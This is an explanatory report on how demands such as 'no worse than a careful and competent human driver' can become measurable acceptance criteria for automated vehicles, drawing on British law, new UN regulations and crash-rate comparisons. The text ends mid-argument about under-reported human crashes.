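# Turning public safety demands on AI systems into testable acceptance criteria

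## What a testable safety criterion contains

People often sum up what the public wants from automated vehicles as "self-driving cars must be no worse than human drivers", and several laws contain something similar. The goal is clear enough, but it is incomplete as a test because it doesn't define what counts as worse or which human drivers set the standard. To be testable, the demand has to become an acceptance criterion, which is a condition the system must meet before release or to stay in use, stated with a measure, a limit and a decision rule. The same problem arises wherever an AI system takes over work in which people can get hurt, but engineers and regulators have made the most progress on it in driving.

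There, the test subject is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while switched on. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. For a driverless taxi service, that might be the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, in any weather except snow.

Suppose such a service covers 10 million miles, and its taxis have 60 crashes, 5 of which injure someone. Human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would have 50 crashes, 10 of them with injuries. Two testers could work honestly from these same records and reach opposite results. One who counts every crash would fail the taxis because their crash rate is 20 per cent higher than that of human drivers, while one who counts only injury crashes would pass them because their rate is half the human rate.

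Even if the two agreed to count every crash, they would still have to settle how slight a bump counts as one. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for comparing ADS and human crash records, describes an analysis of driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo. In 48 per cent of the crashes, the estimated change in the vehicle's speed was under 1 mile per hour. If the same share held for the imaginary taxis, leaving out those contacts would cut their 60 crashes to about 31, well below the human 50. The human figure should fall too, but nobody knows by how much, because people seldom report such bumps. By national estimates cited in the checklist, American police hear of fewer than half of the human crashes that cause injury or damage. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), early published comparisons also disagreed about which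 kind of driver was safer, with fewer than 20 automated-vehicle crashes to work from.

### The blanks to fill

A criterion that compares a system with human drivers has eight blanks. If one stays empty, the tester fills it, perhaps without noticing.

| Blank | What the criterion has to state |
|---|---|
| Harm | Which events count, such as deaths, injuries or all crashes |
| Exposure | The amount of activity over which testers count the harm, such as miles driven |
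| Baseline | Which human drivers supply the comparison |
| Operating conditions | The roads, places, hours and weather that both sides of the comparison share |
| Margin | How much better than the baseline the system must be, or how much worse it may be and still pass |
| Confidence and power | How sure testers must be before they pass a system, and how likely a good system is to pass |
| Protected groups | Whose risk may not rise even if total harm falls |
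| Decision rule | How the results add up to a pass or a fail, who applies the rule and what follows |

A criterion has to measure harm and exposure the same way for the ADS and for human drivers. Studies usually report ADS results per vehicle, as crashes over miles driven. Some have compared these with a human rate that counts crash events, although one event often involves two or more vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues note that counting vehicles instead raises the American human rate by a factor of 1.8, which is enough to reverse the conclusion of many comparisons. Where the boundary of a category is uncertain, a tester can calculate the result under both a narrow and a wide definition, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for police-reportable crashes.

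A per-mile comparison can still be unfair. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with a statistically average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car with fewer safety features and sometimes drives in snow or drunk. The automated car could have the better record without its computer driving better than any human. Choosing which drivers to include in the baseline is partly a policy decision. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a comparison with unimpaired drivers only, and also a goal with no human baseline, that the automated car should never be at fault for a loss.

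Confidence and power guard against opposite mistakes. A high confidence requirement makes it unlikely that a poor system passes by luck. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real, so a test with low power will often fail a good system because there is too little data. A criterion that specifies only the confidence level lets its author choose a test that hardly any system can pass.

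The criterion has a blank for protected groups because total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a result that would easily pass a test based only on total deaths.

Decision rules differ widely. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a two-stage rule. Testers first check the system against a prescribed standard, and a single failure ends the evaluation. If the system passes, they compare its estimated risk with a tolerable level. Waymo's practice is looser. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases new software, from predicted collision rates to cybersecurity. None formally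 outranks the others, and an internal safety board makes the final judgement by considering them together, though a single event has at times been enough to block a deployment. The company sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation starts, but the paper omits those targets, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether a Waymo release should fail.

### One criterion, filled in

The following criterion is hypothetical, and so is every number in it.

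> Across 50 million driverless miles on one city's surface streets, the fleet's rate of police-reported injury crashes per mile must be at least 20 per cent lower, with 95 per cent confidence, than that of human-driven cars on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. The test must give a fleet that is truly 40 per cent safer at least an 80 per cent chance of meeting this condition. The fleet's observed rate of crashes that injure a pedestrian or cyclist must not exceed the human rate. The city's transport regulator applies both crash-rate conditions to audited data, and a fleet that fails either one stops carrying passengers.

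A fleet can fail this criterion in several ways. If human drivers on those streets have three injury crashes per million miles, they would have 150 over 50 million miles. A fleet with 130 crashes over that distance is 13 per cent better than the human drivers and fails because the required margin is 20 per cent. A fleet with 110 is 27 per cent better but also fails, because even a regulator who knows the human rate exactly can be 95 per cent confident only that the true improvement exceeds about 14 per cent. A fleet with 90 meets the injury condition but still fails if it has hurt pedestrians and cyclists more often than human drivers do.

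The pedestrian condition has no confidence requirement, because crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists are rarer and the regulator would have to wait much longer for certainty. As a result, a fleet exactly as safe for these groups as human drivers are would fail roughly half the time by chance.

### Relative, absolute and behavioural criteria

Both conditions in the example are relative. They compare the system with a baseline, which is the measured or modelled performance of human drivers. The limit changes with the baseline, so passing becomes harder if human drivers improve or the fleet expands into a city with safer roads. An absolute criterion instead fixes a rate, such as a number of deaths per hour of operation. Testers then don't need human data to run the test, although whoever chose the rate probably used human data to justify it. A behavioural criterion describes a situation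 on the road and requires the system to respond as a good driver would.

One law can contain all three. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The original version, which the Commission has since amended, defined unreasonable risk in relative terms, as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gave an absolute figure for guidance, one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers could use another measure if they could justify it.

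The behavioural rules in the same regulation are much more specific. One concerns a vehicle that cuts in ahead of the ADS. If the ADS is closing on it at *v* metres per second, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 seconds.

Here 6 is the assumed maximum braking in metres per second squared, 0.1 is the delay in seconds before braking starts, and 0.3 is the time in seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Gentler braking figures apply when passengers are standing or unbelted.

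A test like this needs no crash statistics, and engineers can run it on a track before the vehicle carries anyone. But it can't give a crash rate unless they also know how often each situation arises, and a good average crash rate can hide dangerous behavior in one kind of situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo combines the two approaches for this reason. The company compares its driving system in simulated conflicts with a reference driver model, a computed human driver whose response sets the pass mark. It then requires comparable or better results across groups of scenarios.

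Some behavioural rules are too imprecise to give a pass or fail result. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) contrast two provisions of one UN regulation. One requires a following distance and specifies a measure and a limit, so each test ends in a pass or a fail. The other requires the automated driving system to aim for stable motion within its lane so as not to confuse other road users. For this provision, the manufacturer can do little more than show how the vehicle behaves and argue that this is good enough.

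Two phrases common in the field belong at different points in this scheme. Positive risk balance requires total harm with the system to be lower than with human drivers. A German ethics commission made it prominent, and it has many critics. It is a relative criterion, but most of its details are still unspecified. Absence of unreasonable risk requires that no remaining risk be unacceptable by society's standards, whatever the total. This is not yet a criterion, because someone must first decide what is unacceptable. In *Risk Management Core* (2023), the acceptance criteria define the phrase. The word "absolute" also needs care, because Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, use it for the idea that a safe system carries no risk, which no vehicle in open traffic could satisfy.

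### Evidence before release and after it

The hypothetical criterion above can't be checked before launch, because it needs 50 million driverless miles and the fleet has driven none. The release decision has to rest on a prediction, which developers make from simulation, closed-track tests and supervised driving on public roads. Waymo, for instance, predicts collisions per million miles from events in testing and in earlier service. Some of these events are real collisions, and others are simulations of how an encounter could have ended. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the acceptance criteria in Waymo's process as predicted values until deployment.

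Once the vehicles are in service, investigators can count their crashes. Scanlon and colleagues call this retrospective evidence, and they expect predictions to become less valuable as the vehicles drive more miles. Crash counts do not depend on whether a simulation represented other drivers correctly. But they are available only after people have been hurt, so they cannot replace the judgement made before deployment.

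Because the prediction may be wrong, approval for release can come with limits. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo's safety board also sets the maximum mileage for the fleet, divides it among cities and introduces new software in stages. Capping mileage limits the harm that can occur before anyone can tell from the crash record that the forecast was too optimistic.

Software updates complicate the later check. A fleet may build up a good record over many months and then receive new code with a serious defect. The blog post *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a positive risk balance achieved by the old version may not last in that case. Waymo's reviewers use data from earlier releases only if the old version's behaviour is still relevant to the new one. A criterion for staying in use therefore has to state which versions' data can be counted together.

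Developers combine both sorts of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that the argument cover the choice of acceptance criteria, the proof that the vehicle meets them and the field data showing that it continues to do so. Regulators are also moving toward safety cases. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026. According to a record of the forum's March session on the website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Under such rules, the manufacturer specifies many details of the criteria, and the approval authority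 has to find those choices in the safety case and decide whether to accept them.

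## What laws and the public have asked for

The first step in turning a demand such as "no worse than a human driver" into a criterion is to write out the comparison in full. This means identifying what is being compared with what, what result would satisfy the demand, and which of the eight blanks the wording leaves open. British law and the new UN rules on automated driving are useful to practise on because both rely on nearly the same phrase, "a careful and competent driver", and officials have published much of their reasoning about it.

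### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing how Britain should regulate automated vehicles. They asked respondents to choose among three safety standards and published the results in a January 2022 report.

| Proposed standard | What the system has to match or beat | Responses in favour, out of 89 |
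|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | The record or behaviour of a good driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | A record without any crash that was the driver's fault | 5 |
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | The combined record of everyone now on the road | 24 |

The other 38 respondents proposed variations or something different.

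The average-driver standard is the easiest to interpret. It is a relative criterion, met by any improvement on a baseline that includes drowsy, drunk and disqualified drivers. The competent and careful standard is much harder to meet because, as the Law Commissions point out, such drivers cause very few crashes. It is also harder to measure because police records don't identify these drivers. A tester has to construct the group, for instance by leaving out harm caused by people who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit.

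The fault standard can be read in two ways. Read literally, it sets a limit of zero fault accidents, so the tester needs no human data. A fleet would fail after one blameworthy crash, however many miles it had driven, and the result would depend on the rules for assigning blame. The standard could also refer to drivers with no fault accident on their record in, say, the past five years. Those drivers still have crashes that others cause, and their total crash rate could serve as an ordinary baseline. The few supporters of this standard thought it easier to quantify than careful and competent driving. One respondent, CertiCAV, wanted to replace existing law with a technical definition of fault that a machine could check.

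Many of the 38 other answers filled in one of the blanks differently. The Institute of Highway Engineers asked for at least 75 per cent fewer casualties per kilometre on the same categories of road, while Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have started at 5 per cent and raised the figure every other year. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, kept the comparison with a competent driver but specified one using the most advanced driver assistance available in the UK. Cycling UK proposed a behavioural criterion, that the vehicle should never do anything for which a learner would lose points in a driving test.

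The Law Commissions concluded that the choice of standard was political and belonged to ministers, but they insisted that the standard be measurable. They expected regulators to use it mainly after deployment. Before deployment, it would set expectations that nobody could yet check precisely.

### Two aims in one Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed this advice in part. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a statement of safety principles and pay particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, which gives a tester nothing to measure. The statement must serve two more specific aims, that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles than without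 them.

The first aim requires comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. The second requires comparing the country as it will be with how it would have been without automated vehicles, which can only be estimated.

A vehicle can satisfy one aim without the other. For example, if average drivers in a region have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles and careful and competent drivers would have 70, a fleet with 80 fails the first aim but still prevents 20 crashes for every 100 million miles it takes over from average drivers. A second fleet matches the careful drivers' rate and so meets the first aim. But if its cheap rides persuade people to travel more, so that it covers 150 million miles where people used to drive 100 million, it will have 105 crashes, 5 more than before. Whether road safety has improved then depends on whether one counts crashes or crashes per mile, which the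 Act doesn't specify. A fleet that drew its passengers from buses, which are much safer than other motor vehicles, could also increase crashes.

The Department for Transport expects that meeting the first aim will achieve the second. In its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), it argues that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer overall. This is plausible if the vehicles mostly replace ordinary human driving. But it is an assumption about how people will travel as well as how the vehicles will drive, and only national figures could confirm it.

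### What people said they wanted

The previous British government had already proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver. In its consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the proposal and 39 per cent opposed it. The people and organisations who responded chose to take part, so the split can't be taken to represent the whole public, and it doesn't measure how strict people wanted the law to be. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could reach this level or that it would reduce collisions. Many wanted to know what counted as a competent and careful driver.

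The department later commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants gave the standard moderate support, and accepted it more readily once it was clear that it demanded more than average driving. They often found the phrase ambiguous. They explained it in terms of anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and treating other road users safely, and seldom mentioned statistics or outcomes. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

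The department uses these workshops to argue for principles based on behaviour. Their topic weakens that support, because people discussing the meaning of "careful and competent" will naturally describe how a person drives. A discussion of how many deaths would be acceptable might well have produced numbers. Even in these workshops, a participant suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance similar to the safest few per cent of them.

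Americans' survey answers also vary with what they are asked to compare automated vehicles to. In a December 2024 survey cited by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, 68 per cent of adults thought that safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for traditional cars, and 79 per cent supported a "vision test" requiring the vehicle to detect and respond to things on the road as well as a human driver would. The two views are compatible, since a strict set of standards may include a test of parity with human drivers. But a law based on only one of these answers could be quite different from a law based on only the other.

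### Ten principles and no number

The department's draft statement, published in June 2026, sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, which is the lowest level the Act permits. Its ten principles require a self-driving vehicle to:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
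5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it will operate

Most of these demands describe behaviour, and some are much easier to test than others. An examiner can check whether a vehicle stopped at a red light, but whether it responded to a hazard in a "timely and contextually appropriate" way is a matter of judgement until someone defines those words for a particular situation. British officials have begun defining them by adapting the framework driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach.

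The sixth principle is different because it describes outcomes. A vehicle should improve road safety in Great Britain and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and no manoeuvre on a test track can demonstrate either. The tenth principle is the most specific. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This sets a baseline and some operating conditions, but the draft doesn't specify a measure of harm or a limit.

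The department rejected a stricter standard because it expected delays to deployment and requirements beyond the UN's. It also noted industry's complaint that nobody had defined or could measure anything "higher than careful and competent". Industry's objection also applies to the chosen standard. The department says its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

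The consultation was due to run until September 2026. Subject to its outcome, the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the minister Lightwood (2026) in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The minister also expects the statement to inform decisions about which incidents to investigate and what sanctions to impose, so its wording will still matter after a vehicle is first authorised.

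### Testing the case against a numerical target

The department gives three main reasons for leaving a number out of the statement. Trials in Britain will be too small to provide enough data in the short to medium term. A suitable benchmark is hard to set because risk differs between types of road and local crash records have gaps. And the Secretary of State has to decide on authorisation before the vehicles have a crash record.

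The shortage of data is a serious obstacle, above all for deaths. The Law Commissions cite a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that automated vehicles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they had 20 per cent fewer fatalities than the American average. Showing the same improvement in Britain would take longer because its roads are safer. Fewer miles are needed to show a reduction in less severe harms. The consultation paper cites Waymo's American record of 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles as evidence that current vehicles can outperform average drivers. The department evidently finds such comparisons informative once a fleet is large enough. Britain has no such fleet yet, which is a better reason to delay applying a number than to avoid choosing one.

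The benchmark problem is more serious for a single city than for the whole country. The department accepts that gaps in police records are unlikely to affect national trends noticeably, and the government's road safety strategy already has a numerical target, a 65 per cent cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. A national rate would still be a poor baseline for a taxi service confined to one city. Under the tenth principle, any developer who makes a human comparison should find representative British data, so the draft leaves this difficulty to the developer.

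Crash counts come too late to be used for the first authorisation. That is little reason not to use them when deciding whether a vehicle may stay on the road, which is where the Law Commissions expected a measurable standard to be most useful. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how the authorised fleet is performing, and the draft says this monitoring will assess both of the Act's aims. That assessment has to address how safe careful and competent drivers are. If ministers don't choose a baseline and a limit in advance, whoever writes the annual report will have to choose them after seeing the results.

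One compromise would be to keep behavioural principles for authorisation and publish a numerical criterion for continued use that takes effect once the fleet has driven a stated number of miles. The criterion would provide a check on the behavioural tests. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles may pose different risks from human drivers, and a test modelled on good human driving could easily miss a failure that no human driver would have.

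### One phrase in two UN instruments

The UN rules use the same comparator as the British ones, with the adjectives in reverse order. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved a package of two parallel texts, which belong to separate treaties and have different legal effects. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains this from a Canadian point of view.

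Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that member countries should start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so may explain why to the forum in writing.

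UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement for places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. The June vote did not bring it into force, and in early December 2026 it is still legally a draft. A notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July opened a six-month period for objections, which runs until the end of January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object by then, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. The timetable of roughly a month that UN News reported for the new rules after the vote therefore cannot apply to No. 185.

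Both texts require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to be free from unreasonable risk. The draft that circulated in January 2026 also required that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". This requirement resembles the literal reading of the Law Commissions' fault standard.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade association, supported the global regulation overall but objected to two of these demands. It considered the human comparison too vague, with no defined baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. It considered the collision rule too absolute, because blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking make some crashes unavoidable. It wanted regulators to replace that rule with a test of unreasonable risk, a term that also has no fixed limit. Consumer Reports,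 which usually wants tighter rules than the industry does, agreed that the human comparison was insufficient without objective criteria.

### Guidance that leaves the method open

In May 2026, Britain proposed a passage for the UN's guidance document on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or some other method.

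A fuller version of the passage, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the comparison as a "general concept" that applies to any technology. It allows manufacturers to combine approaches, does not presume that any one is better, and calls for care in selecting, processing and interpreting data about human drivers. On 13 November 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles submitted the guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs for discussion at the forum's session later that month. The May draft of the guidance created no new obligations, so a manufacturer's duties still come from the regulation.

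A good argument for leaving the method open is that a slow shuttle on a campus and a private car on a motorway face different dangers, so a test designed for one might be useless for the other. A computed driver can set a limit for braking when another car cuts in, but it may be little use for judging how a vehicle should behave around a police officer directing traffic. Methods are also changing quickly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls measuring a human benchmark an active area of research and warns against writing an immature version into law.

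The drawback is that two manufacturers can satisfy the same phrase by passing different tests. Suppose one shows that its system avoids as many simulated collisions as a computer model of a driver, while another has examiners score its vehicle against a list of good driving habits. Both arguments may be sound, but the two results don't show which vehicle is safer or whether either would have passed the other's test. An approval authority could accept both methods or find one too easy.

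Countries that apply a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, as Sandhu and colleagues explain, so a vehicle approved in one can go on sale in another without further approval. One authority's leniency can therefore affect other countries. In Britain, a vehicle with type approval must still pass the national self-driving test before it may drive itself on British roads. China's representative told the working party in January that the country's own regulation would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both countries are adding national requirements where the shared wording leaves room for interpretation, which reduces the risk of a weak test but gives up some of the uniformity that the UN rules were meant to bring.

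Authorities have started to compare their interpretations. A workshop on applying the two texts, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026 and can recommend amendments. Without waiting for the workshop to agree, an authority reviewing a safety case can ask the manufacturer to commit to a baseline, a measure and a limit before the final tests. This would at least prevent the manufacturer from choosing the most favourable comparison afterwards.

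Reports from vehicles in service could make fleets easier to compare, whatever method their makers used before approval. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Authorities would also need exposure figures, such as the miles driven with the system switched on. Consumer Reports has urged the American regulator to collect that mileage in any reporting scheme it bases on the UN text.

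## Choosing the harm to count and the unit of exposure

The British and UN texts require a comparison with good human drivers but don't specify which harm to compare. Whoever writes the criterion has to decide how severe a crash must be to count, whether to include crashes that someone else caused, and what to divide the total by. The existing records for human drivers limit all these choices.

### How severe a crash must be

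| Harm counted | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Data build up fastest | Most contacts leave only scratches, and human counts are very uncertain |
| Police-reported crash | Large public databases cover human drivers | People differ in how readily they call the police |
| Any injury | Measures harm to people and is still fairly common | Many human injury crashes go unreported |
| Airbag deployment | A physical event that needs no medical judgement | Misses much of the harm to pedestrians and cyclists |
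| Serious injury or worse | Close to the harm that safety laws aim to prevent | Rare |
| Death | The clearest harm, with the best human records | So rare that a fleet may need hundreds of millions of miles |

These events differ greatly in frequency. Waymo estimates that over 10 million miles on the streets it serves, human-driven cars would be in about 38 crashes that injure someone, 16 that set off an airbag and 2 that seriously injure or kill someone. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* gives a national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Comparing injury crashes therefore takes far fewer miles than comparing deaths.

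Early results on common harms are a good guide to deaths only if common and rare harms decline together, and they may not. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 10 of them fatal, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 500. If the fleet avoided bumps in slow traffic but handles high-speed conflicts no better than people do, it will still have 10 fatal crashes. In the RAVE checklist, Scanlon and colleagues warn against assuming that a percentage reduction in minor crashes carries over to severe ones. The reduction is sometimes larger for more severe crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

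A serious-injury category should include deaths. Otherwise a system's score would improve if it killed people whom a human driver would only have injured. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together for this reason.

Injury counts also depend on whether anyone is in the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passenger. Among the crashes it compares, 28 per cent of ADS crashes and 66 per cent of human crashes injured someone. The ADS figure was 44 per cent when the vehicle had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo points out that its own injury rate includes people outside its cars, and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on having a passenger, have fallen by a similar proportion. Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the purpose, because they reduce injuries but are not evidence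 of better driving.

Towing is a less objective sign of severity than airbag deployment, because an operator may tow a lightly damaged ADS vehicle when a broken sensor prevents it from driving itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds 791 American crashes after which only the ADS vehicle was towed, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle was. A criterion that counted every tow would partly measure how operators recover their vehicles.

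Testers can also use the change in speed on impact to estimate each crash's chance of causing injury, then add up the chances. This uses more information than a yes-or-no injury record and depends less on luck, but the standard risk curves tend to overestimate injuries at low speeds, where most of the crashes happen.

### Involvement or fault

Counting every crash a vehicle is in requires no decision about blame. It also gives a system credit for avoiding crashes that others would have caused, for example by braking when someone runs a red light. But crashes that no driver could have prevented make the measured improvement smaller. If human drivers have 10 crashes, 5 of them unavoidable, a fleet that eliminates 80 per cent of the other 5 still has 6 crashes, which is a measured improvement of 40 per cent.

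Counting only the crashes that were the vehicle's fault comes closer to measuring whether it drives responsibly. But fault is a legal finding, and Waymo doesn't publish it. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, have instead counted how often other people made liability claims against the vehicle's insurance. Human drivers have claims records too, so the same measure can be used for them.

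Written accounts of crashes are a weaker basis for assigning blame because the operator writes them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one. The model identified the ADS vehicle as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, despite instructions to rely on the contact alone.

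A fault-only criterion could also pass a car that brakes so abruptly that other drivers run into it. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study behind the figures above, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. If the second rate had risen, a fault-only count could have missed it. It is therefore safer to count all crashes involving the car in the main condition and add a second condition on liability claims or crashes in which the car is the striking vehicle.

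The criterion also needs to define when a vehicle counts as involved in a crash. The American reporting rules include a vehicle that contributes to a crash without touching anything, for instance by swerving so that two others collide. Waymo leaves such cases out of its comparison because police databases don't list untouched vehicles. This treats both sides alike, but the results omit the harm that vehicles cause without contact.

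### Miles, hours or trips

Nearly all the research measures crash rates per unit of distance. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues catalogued almost 20 studies comparing ADS crash rates with a benchmark, and every one used miles or kilometres. They borrow three tests for an exposure measure from insurance practice: it should be proportional to the expected loss, objective and inexpensive to verify, and consistent with past use. Miles do well on the last two but less well on proportionality, because a mile in a crowded city centre carries more risk than a mile in a quiet suburb. The human baseline has to allow for that difference.

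Measuring exposure in hours counts time spent waiting in traffic, when another vehicle can still hit the car. But the number of deaths an hourly limit permits per mile depends on speed. The European Commission's guidance figure is one death per 10 million hours. In that time, a fleet averaging 15 miles per hour covers 150 million miles, and a fleet averaging 60 miles per hour covers 600 million. To meet the limit, the faster fleet can have only a quarter as many deaths per mile.

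Trips are a better unit than miles for judging a driverless taxi service, although miles are better for judging how well the taxis drive. A per-trip rate best matches a passenger's question about how risky a journey is, and it includes extra driving that a per-mile rate hides. Suppose a taxi travels 3 miles empty to collect someone for a 5-mile journey that the person would otherwise have driven. If the taxi's crash rate per mile is 20 per cent lower than the person's, its expected crashes are proportional to 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, compared with 5 for the private car, so the trip is 28 per cent more likely to involve a crash.

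### Crashes and crashed vehicles

After choosing miles, a tester still has to avoid setting a fleet's crashed vehicles against a human count of crash events. Waymo's safety page shows how far the two counts differ, using American police-reported figures for 2022, when vehicles travelled 3.2 trillion miles:

- 5,930,496 crashes ÷ 3.2 million million miles = 1.9 crashes per million miles
- 10,528,849 crashed vehicles ÷ 3.2 million million miles = 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles

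The second rate describes how often an individual car is in a crash. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles.

A fleet that matches the human record has 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Compared with 1.9, it will seem to crash about 78 per cent more often than people do. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 will look 35 per cent worse than human drivers when it is 24 per cent better. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a similar error in a study that counted people killed instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Both errors can be corrected by counting vehicles in the raw crash records.

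Counting injured people would reflect the burden on society better than counting crashes, since a crash that injures four people is worse than one that injures one. But Waymo argues that the number of injured people per mile would fall as a fleet grew, even if the cars drove no better, because when two fleet cars collide, both cars' miles count but the injured people count only once. The federal reports also record only the worst injury in each crash, which isn't enough to calculate a rate per person.

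Some reports give miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. The RAVE paper shows how this misleads with two imaginary systems, each of which drives 250,000 miles further between crashes than its human benchmark.

| | Human miles per crash | System miles per crash | Human crashes per million miles | System crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1 | 25% |
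| Second system | 250,000 | 500,000 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Over 10 million miles, the first system prevents about 3 crashes and the second prevents 20. Crashes per mile show this difference directly because, over a fixed distance, the rate is proportional to the number of crashes. These rates can also be added, so 2 minor crashes and 1 serious crash per million miles make 3 crashes per million miles. In miles per crash, the same rates are 500,000 and 1,000,000, and the combined figure is 333,333, not their sum.

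### Crashes the police never hear about

Operators and human drivers also report different shares of their crashes. Until June 2025, American operators had to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage or injury. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then introduced a $1,000 threshold for crashes with only property damage, with exceptions such as crashes involving no other vehicle. For human drivers, NHTSA estimates cited by Waymo suggest that 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

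If 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing, police records contain 68 per cent of them. The correction therefore multiplies the recorded rate by 1/(1 − 0.32), or 1.47. Suppose police records give a human rate of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet that reports everything has 2.4. The result depends heavily on the missing share:

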